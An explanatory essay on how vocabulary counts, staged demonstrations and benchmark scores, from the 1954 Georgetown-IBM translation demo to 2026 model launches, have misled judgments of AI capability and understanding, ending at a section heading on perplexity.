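# How vocabulary counts, demonstrations and test scores have misled judgments of machine understanding

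## What a headline measure of AI capability claims

A headline measure of AI capability is a single number or event that companies, researchers or journalists use to tell a wide audience how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Since the 1950s, such measures have included the number of words a translation program could handle, staged demonstrations, chess ratings and wins in Turing tests, in which judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine. The most common today are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of these measures are accurate records of what happened, and the mistakes come mostly from what readers infer from them.

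Ubell's *It's all done by machine* (1954), on the front page of the New York Herald Tribune on 8 January 1954, reported that an IBM computer with a vocabulary of 250 words had translated Russian sentences into English in under ten seconds each. On 3 September 2026, the news site Axios published Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and GPT-6 Astra was a new model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The claim circulated with a figure of 99.9%, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions.

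The two machines have almost nothing in common, yet a reader who accepts either headline draws the same four inferences from the reported result: the system would succeed at similar tasks, it has a general ability (to translate, or to learn what people can learn), it must in some sense understand, and certain things will therefore follow in the world. Ubell's report had material for each inference, including a machine that fell quiet "as if thinking" and a hope of supplying whole libraries of Western technical works to poorer countries. The general ability claimed in 2026 was AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

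### From a result to a general ability

The observed result is what a particular system produced on particular items on a particular occasion. To establish it, a reader needs a record of the items, the scoring and the test setup, or harness, meaning the prompts, tools, time and software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% with software that gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Because the setup can change a score this much, careful writers use "capability" to mean what a system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do. A rested runner may be capable of running ten kilometres in an hour on a flat road but usually take the bus.

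The inference to success on similar tasks has two parts. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which adapts the theory of psychological testing to AI, uses "generalization" for the inference to new items from the same source and "extrapolation" for the inference to other tests of the same kind.

Measuring generalization is like conducting an opinion poll. The score is the average penalty over n test items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between them. Its purpose is to estimate the average penalty over every item of that kind, most of which nobody has tried. The estimate is good when the system had no prior access to the items, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. According to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release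 for the translation demonstration, the computer translated more than sixty sentences, all smoothly. These were not a random sample of Russian technical prose, because the machine could translate only sentences built from its 250 stored words. Even a perfect run on a random sample of sixty would have been compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, since a system that fails one time in twenty gets through sixty items without a mistake about 5% of the time.

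Rankings often hold up better than scores when results are extrapolated beyond the original test. ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs name the object in a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, programs did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. Scores fell further in an example from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because exposure to old flaws might have inflated those scores, OpenAI built a second set from flaws of the preceding three months. Astra still led on that set, with 39.0% to Sol's 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so the size of the drop does not measure memorization.

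Every test of a general ability is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. How good a proxy it is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A mathematics exam full of long word problems has low construct validity for a pupil who is still learning the language, because her mark depends on her reading as well as her arithmetic. Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and so whether to let it file taxes or teach children, and do not really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

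To make this inference, a reader needs a definition of the ability, items that cover its range, and a scoring rule that rewards actual success. ImageNet's scoring rule was weak because it accepted an answer if any of a program's five guesses was the right label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program earned full marks if its list included the right breed along with a tiger, a pirate and a shovel. It earned nothing if it listed only similar breeds and street objects, even though each was plausible for a photograph of a dog on a street.

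OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, while ARC Prize defines it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Performance on unfamiliar games is direct evidence of efficient learning but only indirect evidence of the ability to do paid work. ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but declined to call the model AGI, and noted that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. Labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" are no substitute for a definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that, across 56 benchmarks, model rankings agree as closely between tests of differently named abilities as between tests of the same one.

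### Three accounts of understanding

The next inference runs from ability to understanding, and the evidence it needs depends on what the word means.

On a behavioural account, understanding a subject means responding correctly and reliably to new cases in it. The evidence for this is success on problems that the system could not have met before and that are too varied to answer by rote. ARC-AGI-3 supplies such evidence. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. It found that Astra, with the more favourable software, used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. A behaviourist can accept that as a sign of understanding, at least of games like these.

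On a mechanistic account, right answers have to come from the right kind of internal process, such as a model of how a game works rather than a store of remembered moves, so the evidence has to include what goes on inside the system. ARC Prize saw Astra write compact notes that tracked objects, positions and rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, took those notes as vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and regretted how little outsiders knew about how the system works. His caution is reasonable, since the notes a model writes are not a full record of what it computes. The 1954 machine's internal process is known because its makers wrote every rule, and IBM itself said in its press release that the "brain" could not think independently.

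On a stricter account, only a conscious grasp of meaning counts as understanding. In the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. He understands no Chinese, yet his answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The linguists behind the 1954 demonstration had already done something similar with real people. They gave Russian sentences and written instructions to government officials who knew no Russian, and the officials produced the right translations by following the instructions. A behaviourist would agree with Searle that these officials did not understand Russian, but would say so because a test could expose their limits. With six rules and 250 words, they would have failed on almost any sentence from outside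 the set. If the rules had covered the whole language, the behaviourist and Searle would disagree, and no test score could settle the disagreement. Someone who holds Searle's view would need evidence about which physical systems are conscious, and there is no agreed theory of that.

Most claims in the chain can be judged without answering that question. Testers can check the result, success on similar tasks and general ability by observing performance, and they can judge most consequences by what the outputs do. A working software attack gives the same access whether or not its author understood it. How people ought to treat the system itself is an exception, because that may well depend on consciousness. Knowing how a system reaches its answers is still useful evidence for these judgments, because it helps to predict where the system will fail. For judging claims about capability, then,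 a workable definition of understanding is whatever lets a system handle new cases correctly for the right reasons.

### Consequences, and confidence in the whole chain

The consequences of an AI capability depend on more than the capability itself. In 1954 someone had to punch every Russian sentence onto cards before the computer could translate it, which slowed translation however fast the machine ran. In 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, and it released a version that refuses to write demonstration attacks. How much Astra helps attackers therefore depends partly on how reliably it refuses. Forecasting a system's effects requires evidence about access, cost, safeguards and the behaviour of the people involved, which a test score does not provide.

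Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the chain of inferences to a bridge, an image they borrow from the testing theorist Michael Kane. A single failed span can make the bridge impossible to cross. Doubts about the individual inferences also accumulate. A reader who is 80% confident in each of the four inferences, given the one before, should be only about 41% confident in the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Such confidence is calibrated when it matches how often claims of that kind prove true. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

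Reporting a result's limits is not enough to keep readers from overestimating it. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, found that the 1954 reports all stressed how limited the experiment was, but the newspapers all repeated the forecasts of rapid progress. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who started the project, conceded that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one back, but called the feasibility of machine translation "definitely established".

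### Two kinds of error

Either of Astra's two scores, seen alone, can lead a reader to misjudge what the model can do. The model scored 99.9% with the memory features its maker provides and 62.7% through a bare interface. Someone who saw only the higher score might expect the same performance through the bare interface, and someone who saw only the lower one would underrate what the model does with the memory features.

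Low scores need as much scrutiny as high ones. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict how 15-year-olds were faring, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. The best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for household hardship and 0.19 for school grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the conclusion that such outcomes are unpredictable in principle, because the survey left out influences that mattered and because other researchers reached 0.53 when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties. A poor result is evidence of inability only if the test gave a fair chance of success. Experts can also underrate AI in advance, as ARC Prize did when it expected machines to go on needing more actions than people in its games.

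Overestimating and underestimating a system's abilities can both create risks. Kearns points to medical harm when hospitals or companies overestimate what a system can do and deploy it too early. Underestimating a system can leave people unprepared. If testers had missed Astra's skill at attacking software, OpenAI would have had less reason to strengthen its safeguards before release.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) urges scepticism towards claims of human-like reasoning because the companies promoting them stand to profit. That is a good reason to want outside checks, but weak evidence that the ability is absent. ARC Prize, which does not sell the model, still found a large advance when it ran Astra on its own software. A higher standard of proof will reduce false credit, but it also means that more real abilities will be missed, so the right standard depends on the decision.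 A hospital choosing diagnostic software should demand strong evidence that the ability is there, while a team asking whether a model could help attackers should act on much weaker evidence.

### Questions to put to any measure

- **What did the system do?** The answer should describe the task and the outcome, such as "translated sixty prepared sentences", before anyone uses a word like "translates" or "reasons".
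- **Under what conditions?** With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 through the standard software and 96.7% through the software that preserves its working state.
- **In how many attempts?** On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does, OpenAI reported a success rate for Astra of 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four. A user who cannot tell the good attempt from the bad ones should expect something nearer the lower figure.
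- **Compared with whom?** The comparison that spread in September 2026 was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. As Constantin pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), those figures came from different test setups; on the same setup it was 62.7% against 7.8%. Human baselines need the same care: ARC Prize's median covers only the players who completed a level.
- **What does the result predict?** A reader should be able to say what would count against the claim, and by when. Dostert's forecast of working translation in important fields within "five, perhaps three years" could be checked by 1959.

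## Judging a demonstration

In a demonstration, a system's makers show it to an audience, usually on cases they have picked. One real success shows that a machine can do the task in at least one case. The audience can't tell from it how often the system succeeds, or on which other cases, because the makers decide what the audience sees.

The translation demonstration of 7 January 1954 is a good case to learn from because much of the evidence behind it has survived. Paul Garvin, the Georgetown University linguist who wrote its rules, published 49 of the Russian sentences and 137 of the dictionary entries in 1967. Hutchins (2004) used them in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* to trace the program's steps by hand, which nobody in the audience could do.

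### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

At IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards, and a 701 computer printed English translations. The program used six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. Many of those entries were only stems or endings, so the vocabulary was smaller than the newspapers reported.

Hutchins counts 61 distinct sentences. Most concerned organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". About twenty dealt with other subjects, among them law, military affairs and a man called Vladimir who is late for work. The press reported only twelve sentences and preferred the general ones, three of which IBM had supplied in its press release. Chemical Week's *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954) took the later sentences as proof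 that the first was "no accident". But they came from the same prepared set, so they did not test the system on new material.

Reporters made claims that went well beyond the prepared set. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, told New York Times readers that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store or the languages it could translate. Kenny (1954), in *Robot translates nimbly*, wrote that the computer would handle a different language just as easily. Ubell predicted a machine that could distinguish an airport apron from a kitchen apron. No other reporter mentioned that forecast, and Hutchins suspects that Ubell made it up.

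The project's leaders also made forecasts. Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or one rule for every 200. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 entries, or one for every 42. Dostert was therefore assuming that each rule would cover almost five times as many words in a full-sized system, where words have more meanings to choose between. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told Plumb that the company would design a machine specially for translation. Hurd expected it in three to five years, and the Georgetown linguists believed they could finish their part by then.

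But according to IBM's press release, handling even this small part of two languages took two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, a figure few reporters repeated.

### How the program told "angle" from "coal"

The example that newspapers used to explain the program was the Russian stem *ugl-*, which can belong to a word for "angle" or a word for "coal". Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code told the program which rule to apply. The second and third were markers for the rules to find. These are the entries that matter here, as Hutchins gives them:

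| Entry | First English equivalent | Second English equivalent | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ugl-* | coal | angle | 121 | none | 25 |
| *-a* | of | (blank) | 131 | 222 | 25 |
| *-ya* | of | (blank) | 131 | 221 | 25 |

Suppose the card contains *vyelyichyina ugla*, "magnitude of angle". The first word has a single translation, which the program copies out. The second takes three steps:

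1. The program finds no entry for *ugla* as a whole, so it splits the word into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*.
2. Code 121 on the stem calls up a rule that reads the second code of the next entry. If that code is 221, the program takes the first English equivalent, and if it is 222, the second. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program takes "angle".
3. Code 131 on the ending calls up a rule that looks for the number 23 in the third code of the entry before. The stem has 25 there, so the program takes "of" and puts it in front of the noun.

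With *uglya* the ending carries 221, and the result is "of coal".

In this example the spelling settled the meaning, though Ubell told his readers that rules of "syntax and context" did. The Russian forms that mean "of angle" and "of coal", *ugla* and *uglya*, belong to separate words and differ by a letter. A dictionary that listed them as two ordinary entries would have produced the same English without any rule.

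The codes were more contrived for words that did present a real choice. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or, roughly, "is". Garvin gave it the translations "appears" and "constitutes" and made the choice depend on a code attached to the preceding word. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears" because the only sentence that used it with this verb had him appearing for work late in the morning. Even if "director" had been added to the dictionary, the program's translation of the ordinary Russian for "Vladimir is the director" would have begun "Vladimir appears". In another sentence, "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the code that produced "constitutes" was on the word for "compounds", although the verb's subject is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

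### Was the demonstration a fake?

Garvin had chosen sentences that avoided most of the difficulties of translation. Michael Zarechnak, another member of the Georgetown group, later pointed out that they included no negatives, no questions and none with more than one clause. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator into English has to add "a" and "the", but Garvin picked sentences that needed very few. The rules used only neighbouring items, and they translated each case ending as one fixed preposition or left it out. The system could not have handled "The process does not work if the ore is wet", which has a negative and two clauses.

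Rival researchers complained that the computer must have stored the sentences whole and that the Georgetown group was passing them off as translations. Christine Montgomery, defending the group decades later, replied that its members had specified the program carefully, that it ran, and that it generated its translations by rules with a basis in linguistics. Garvin himself defended the work by arguing that the rules dealt with the two basic decisions in any translation, which words to select and how to arrange them.

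The steps for *ugla* show that the program did assemble its English from parts, so the defenders are right on the literal charge. Hutchins accepts their case for the chemistry sentences, because with more nouns in its dictionary the program could have handled other statements of the form "X is produced out of Y". He rejects it for the general sentences, because their codes were made for the demonstration and could not have been extended. Using a code that works in only one sentence is not very different from storing that sentence. Reporters had given most space to the general sentences, which were the weakest evidence of a general method.

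### The first-step fallacy

Dostert called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. Despite its apparent modesty, the comparison presupposes that machine translation would advance as aviation did, from a first flight to airliners. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had appointed in 1951 to survey the prospects of machine translation, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake of treating a limited early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed if the work continues.

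The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the term well known. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he applied it to STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems stated in English. Bobrow had described STUDENT as a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language and expected further work to produce much more sophisticated systems. Dreyfus replied that five years had passed without one. In his view, researchers throughout the 1960s repeatedly solved a restricted problem with a method made for it, reported the result cautiously, and then presented it as the beginning of something general. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

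Pointing out the fallacy removes a bad reason for optimism but does not show that the goal is out of reach. Dreyfus went on to argue that digital computers, which lack bodies and follow explicit rules, would stay far from human understanding of language. Digital computers now translate Russian fluently and converse in it, though not because anyone extended STUDENT or the codes of 1954. A weak early demonstration is a reason to doubt that its method will go far, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a different method will succeed.

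An observer has to see how the method handles more cases to judge the method itself. At Georgetown, the 1954 method failed that test. The demonstration attracted money, one of Dostert's aims. The Central Intelligence Agency provided about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and a good deal more later. A team of more than twenty examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. The dictionary entries did not record whether a word was a noun or a verb, so a new word needed codes that suited the particular words around it.

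In Moscow, researchers had a small English-to-Russian system with 952 English words ready to demonstrate by 1956. It too made a series of two-way choices based on nearby words. But its designers put grammatical information in the dictionary and kept the translation program separate, which Hutchins judges made the system easy to extend to new subjects. An audience who saw only the printed translations could not have told which of the two designs would be easier to develop further.

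A. F. R. Brown, a member of the Georgetown project, worked in a way that would have produced useful evidence of whether a method was becoming general. He wrote procedures that translated one French sentence, tried them on a second, added whatever was missing, and moved on to a third. As a method becomes more general, the number of additions per sentence should fall towards zero. Anyone who claims that a demonstration is a first step could publish this count.

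### When a demonstration becomes the standard

By the mid-1960s the agencies that had paid for machine translation were disappointed, and they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's 1966 report, contains the unedited output of four recent systems on the same Russian article about space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, turned the guinea pigs into "maritime piglets" and left the word for rats in Russian. In the Air Force's version, the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". Next to these passages the committee printed eleven clear English sentences from the 1954 program and remarked that the earlier samples were more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

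Hutchins considers the comparison unfair. The 1954 program was demonstrated on sentences its makers had chosen, while the later systems had to translate an article that wasn't written to suit them. The difference in quality therefore reflects the difficulty of the input at least as much as the quality of the systems. Hutchins goes too far in saying that the committee ignored how limited the experiment was, since it described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and said in a footnote that excellent output on such text had no practical significance. Even so, a reader who sees clean sentences from 1954 beside garbled paragraphs from 1964 will naturally conclude that ten years of research had made machine translation worse.

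The committee reported better evidence in the same chapter. A 1965 study tested readers on the same Russian documents in three English versions: a conventional human translation, raw output from the Air Force system, and that output corrected by an editor. In physics, readers of the raw output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension score was 29% lower. With edited output, the differences were 3%, 11% and 13%. Only the translation varied, so the figures measure how good the translations were. They support the committee's view that the output was slow and unpleasant to read, but they also show that it was far from useless, which is easy to miss when comparing it with a polished demonstration.

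### Four checks on a staged success

*Who chose the inputs?* In the 1954 demonstration, the people who wrote the program's rules also wrote the test sentences. An observer who learns this should limit the claim to the kinds of input shown, and can then look for kinds that are missing. If sixty sentences contain no negatives, the most likely explanation is that the program could not handle negatives.

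*How many attempts failed?* Ubell reported that random errors shut the computer down twice during the demonstration, which he called "nervous breakdowns". IBM called the event an unqualified success in its press release and mentioned neither shutdown. Two hardware faults hardly affect the case for the translation method, but the omission shows how easily an official account can leave out failures. Unreported failures matter more when the audience sees only a recording. If a system succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails nine times out of ten will therefore give its makers at least one successful take in twenty about 88% of the time.

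*What did people do out of sight?* Reporters were rightly impressed that the operator knew no Russian, because this meant she could not have helped. Before the demonstration, however, people had chosen the sentences and coded each entry, and the IBM mathematician Peter Sheridan had spent six months setting up the machine. Such preparation is legitimate, but it becomes a problem when each new sentence would need as much of it as the last.

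*Can an outsider supply a new case?* Dostert told Plumb that the machine would ring a bell if it was given a misprint or an incoherent statement. The bell would not have shown discernment, because a program that recognizes only stored words cannot distinguish a misprint from a correct word it has not stored. It would presumably have rung for almost any Russian sentence from the audience.

The last of the four checks is the hardest to evade. At a conference in Teddington, near London, in September 1961, a group under Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed excellent machine translations from the newspaper Pravda. Audience members offered other Russian texts, but the demonstrators refused them all. Hutchins concludes that there had clearly been deception, and adds that Georgetown had not sanctioned the event. A refusal leaves the audience with no evidence beyond the cases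 it was shown, though it does not always prove fraud, since a prototype may be fragile or secret.

### The Gemini video and Devin

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. A person draws a duck, plays with cups and makes hand gestures, while a voice answers promptly, as if the model were watching and listening. The next day Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, reported that the conversation had not happened live. Google told her that its staff had prompted the model with still frames from the footage and typed text.

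In one scene of the video, the person silently makes three hand shapes and the voice recognizes rock, paper, scissors. The actual prompt, which Google showed in a blog post about making the video, contained the three pictures together, a typed question about what the person was doing, and a hint that it was a game. Someone had already picked out the informative moments for the model and narrowed the range of answers.

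Google replied that it had disclosed the shortened delays and answers in the video's description. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, added that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what using Gemini could be like, to inspire developers. If the prompts and outputs were real, the model could identify the game from three chosen stills and a hint, which was a notable ability in 2023. But shortening the delays does not explain why the video left out the hint, which viewers had no reason to suspect. People who believed the video were wrong about what the model could do in 2023, but anyone who dismissed the whole idea as fiction would soon have been wrong too, because Google has since released assistants that do talk about live video.

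A demonstration can also show real output that does not match the job. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as the first AI software engineer. One of its launch videos showed Devin doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The job involved running a program that finds road damage in photographs. Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called *Internet of Bugs*, compared the video with the customer's request. He objected that the customer had wanted instructions for running the program on a rented server, which Devin did not provide, and that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written. Viewers had to read the original request to notice that the output did not match it.

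Cognition had also published stronger evidence than the video. For a technical report, it tested Devin on 570 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Devin fixed 79 of them, or 13.9%, when the best earlier result under comparable conditions was about 2%. The random draw satisfies the first check, and the published failures satisfy the second. Unlike the video, the report established that Devin was a large advance and that it failed on about six problems in seven.

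Once Devin was on sale, outsiders could test it on their own tasks. In January 2025, three researchers at the company Answer.AI reported that it had failed fourteen of the twenty tasks they gave it and succeeded at three, with unclear results on the other three. Twenty tasks from one team are a small sample, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, but the test was still a better guide for a buyer at the time than a video of one job.

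### When one success is enough

Some claims need only one success. A single genuine run proves that a computer can translate at least some Russian by rule, and Hutchins credits the 1954 demonstration with showing this when earlier work on machine translation had been theoretical. Similarly, one solution is enough to show that a machine has solved a particular open problem, however many attempts failed, provided the solution is correct, is new and answers the problem as posed.

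A claim made in October 2025 failed because the results were not new. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues them, called the post a "dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that his site listed a problem as open when he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

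The mathematics in those papers was not in dispute, so checking the proofs again would not have exposed the mistake. The mistake was to infer that a problem listed as open had been unsolved until then. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicized the work, said that he had meant only solutions in the literature and that finding them was valuable because such searches are hard. The ridicule that followed the post made it easy to overlook that matching a problem to an old paper that uses different terms is indeed a useful skill, though a different one from producing a new proof.

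Eleven months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof is in a form that can be checked by a proof checker, a program that goes through an argument line by line and accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier lines, regardless of how fluent or persuasive the argument sounds.

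The formal check removes most of the worries about staging. The makers did not choose an easy input, because the Clay Institute had published the problem a quarter of a century earlier. Failed attempts do not weaken the proof, because retrying cannot make a false step pass. Anyone with the files can repeat the check. Human readers still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top of the file expresses the problem they care about. For example, they need to see whether it allows an outside force. The official problem does, so OpenAI's result answers it, but the case without a force was a separate question. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for that case on 20 November, also with heavy use of AI.

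The proof does not show how often the system succeeds on problems this difficult. To show that, OpenAI would have to list the problems it tried, including those on which it made no progress. The proof also does not show how much work went into finding it. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years for one agent working continuously. A laboratory that can run so many agents has a very different capability from a user who runs one agent for an afternoon.

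The human share is even harder to establish. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In the Erdős episode, a search of the published literature settled who had been first. Here the disputed ideas were unpublished, and a proof checker can confirm every line of the argument but not where the idea came from. The evidence would have to come from correspondence, prompt logs and training records.

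## Judging a vocabulary count or other measure of size

A measure of size is a number for how much a system contains or can take in, such as the number of words a speech recognizer knows, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a language model, or the length of text the model can read at once. Producing this number doesn't require a staged demonstration, but using it to judge capability assumes that a system with a higher number can do more. Speech researchers examined that assumption in the 1970s and proposed a better measure, perplexity, which OpenAI brought back in November 2026 as a measure of progress in AI.

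### The 1,000-word target

Early speech recognizers identified one spoken word at a time by comparing its sound with a stored pattern for every word in the program's vocabulary. With no grammar to narrow the choice, a 200-word program had to consider 200 candidates each time, so the size of its vocabulary was a reasonable guide to how hard its task was. People who knew nothing about acoustics, including those who funded the research, could also understand the number.

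By the end of the 1960s those people had reason to want targets they could check. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the committee that reviewed machine translation, published a scathing letter about speech recognition in 1969. He compared its attraction for funders to that of "extracting gold from the sea". ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then asked a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) what a speech programme could achieve. According to Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the group considered a 10,000-word system that would work over the telephone by 1973. It decided that three years was too short, and in May 1971 recommended a more modest target for 1976. Of the four systems the programme produced, only CMU's Harpy met that target.

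| Condition | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | highly artificial syntax | document requests in a restricted grammar |
| Speakers | many, cooperative, with a General American accent | three men and two women |
| Setting | quiet room, good microphone | computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | slight | 20 to 30 sentences per speaker |
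| Semantic error | under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | a few times real time on a fast computer | 80 times real time on a much slower one |

Semantic error is the share of requests that the machine would misinterpret in a way that causes the wrong action, so a misheard "the" may do no harm. On the computer the study group had assumed, Harpy would have processed speech faster than people talk.

The result met a target published five years earlier, but its first row is misleading by itself. A thousand common words cover most of everyday conversation, so people who hear that a machine understands 1,011 words may assume it can follow a chat. But Harpy could process only requests that fitted the grammar its makers had written.

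Another CMU system, Hearsay-II, provides a cleaner test of how much the word count matters, because CMU ran it on the same 1,011 words under two grammars. Its semantic error was about 16% with the simpler grammar, AIX05, and 26% with the more complex one, AIX15.

### Counting effective choices

A speech recognizer's job is harder when more words could plausibly come next. In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues at IBM proposed measuring this with perplexity, which they derived from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible next words have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

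H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the perplexity is 2 to the power H.

Ten equally likely digits each have probability 1/10, so the entropy H is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and the perplexity is 10. With n equally likely words, the perplexity is always n, which is why a plain word count worked for isolated words.

Suppose four words are possible, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. The perplexity is about 3.4, which means the recognizer's choice is as uncertain as one among 3.4 equally likely words. Perplexity can be far smaller than the vocabulary count. If one word in a vocabulary of 1,000 has a 99% chance of coming next and the other 999 share the remaining 1% equally, the perplexity is only 1.13.

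In real speech the probabilities change after every word, so researchers average the entropy over many positions before converting it. Jelinek and colleagues published values for three tasks of the time. Here they are with random digits added for comparison:

| Task | Vocabulary | Word perplexity | Entropy per word (bits) | Dynamic branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 6.41 | 2.68 | 35 |
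| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.74 | 2.95 | 7.32 |
| Random digits | 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 10 |
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 21.11 | 4.40 | 1,000 |

The CMU task had the largest vocabulary but the fewest effective choices per word, 6.41, compared with 10 per digit in a string of digits. A five-word request was about as uncertain as a random four-digit number, since 6.41⁵ is roughly 10,800 and there are 10,000 such numbers. The IBM-Lasers task had nearly as large a vocabulary but more than three times as many effective choices per word.

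The last column gives an alternative measure, which roughly counts the words the grammar permits next and ignores how likely each one is. By that count the CMU task seems almost five times as hard as IBM-Raleigh, but its perplexity is lower. Jelinek and colleagues used counterexamples to argue that neither vocabulary size nor branching factors were adequate measures of difficulty.

In a 1983 passage that Kube-Dojo quotes, Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Robert Mercer went further and called vocabulary size by itself "practically useless as a measure of difficulty" for artificial tasks. They were right about tasks like those in the table, where designers can combine any vocabulary with any grammar.

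Harpy's word count exaggerated the breadth of what it could understand, but what it did was not trivial. Its makers had found an efficient way to search a network of permitted sentences on a weak computer. *Formal definition* (1997), a page from the EAGLES handbook on spoken-language systems, describes the tasks of Harpy and Hearsay as easier than digit recognition because the language constraints were so strong. That comparison can make the engineering look easier than it was. A recognizer has to exploit those constraints while it works out where one word stops and the next begins, and Hearsay-II made three times as many errors as Harpy.

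### Where perplexity fails too

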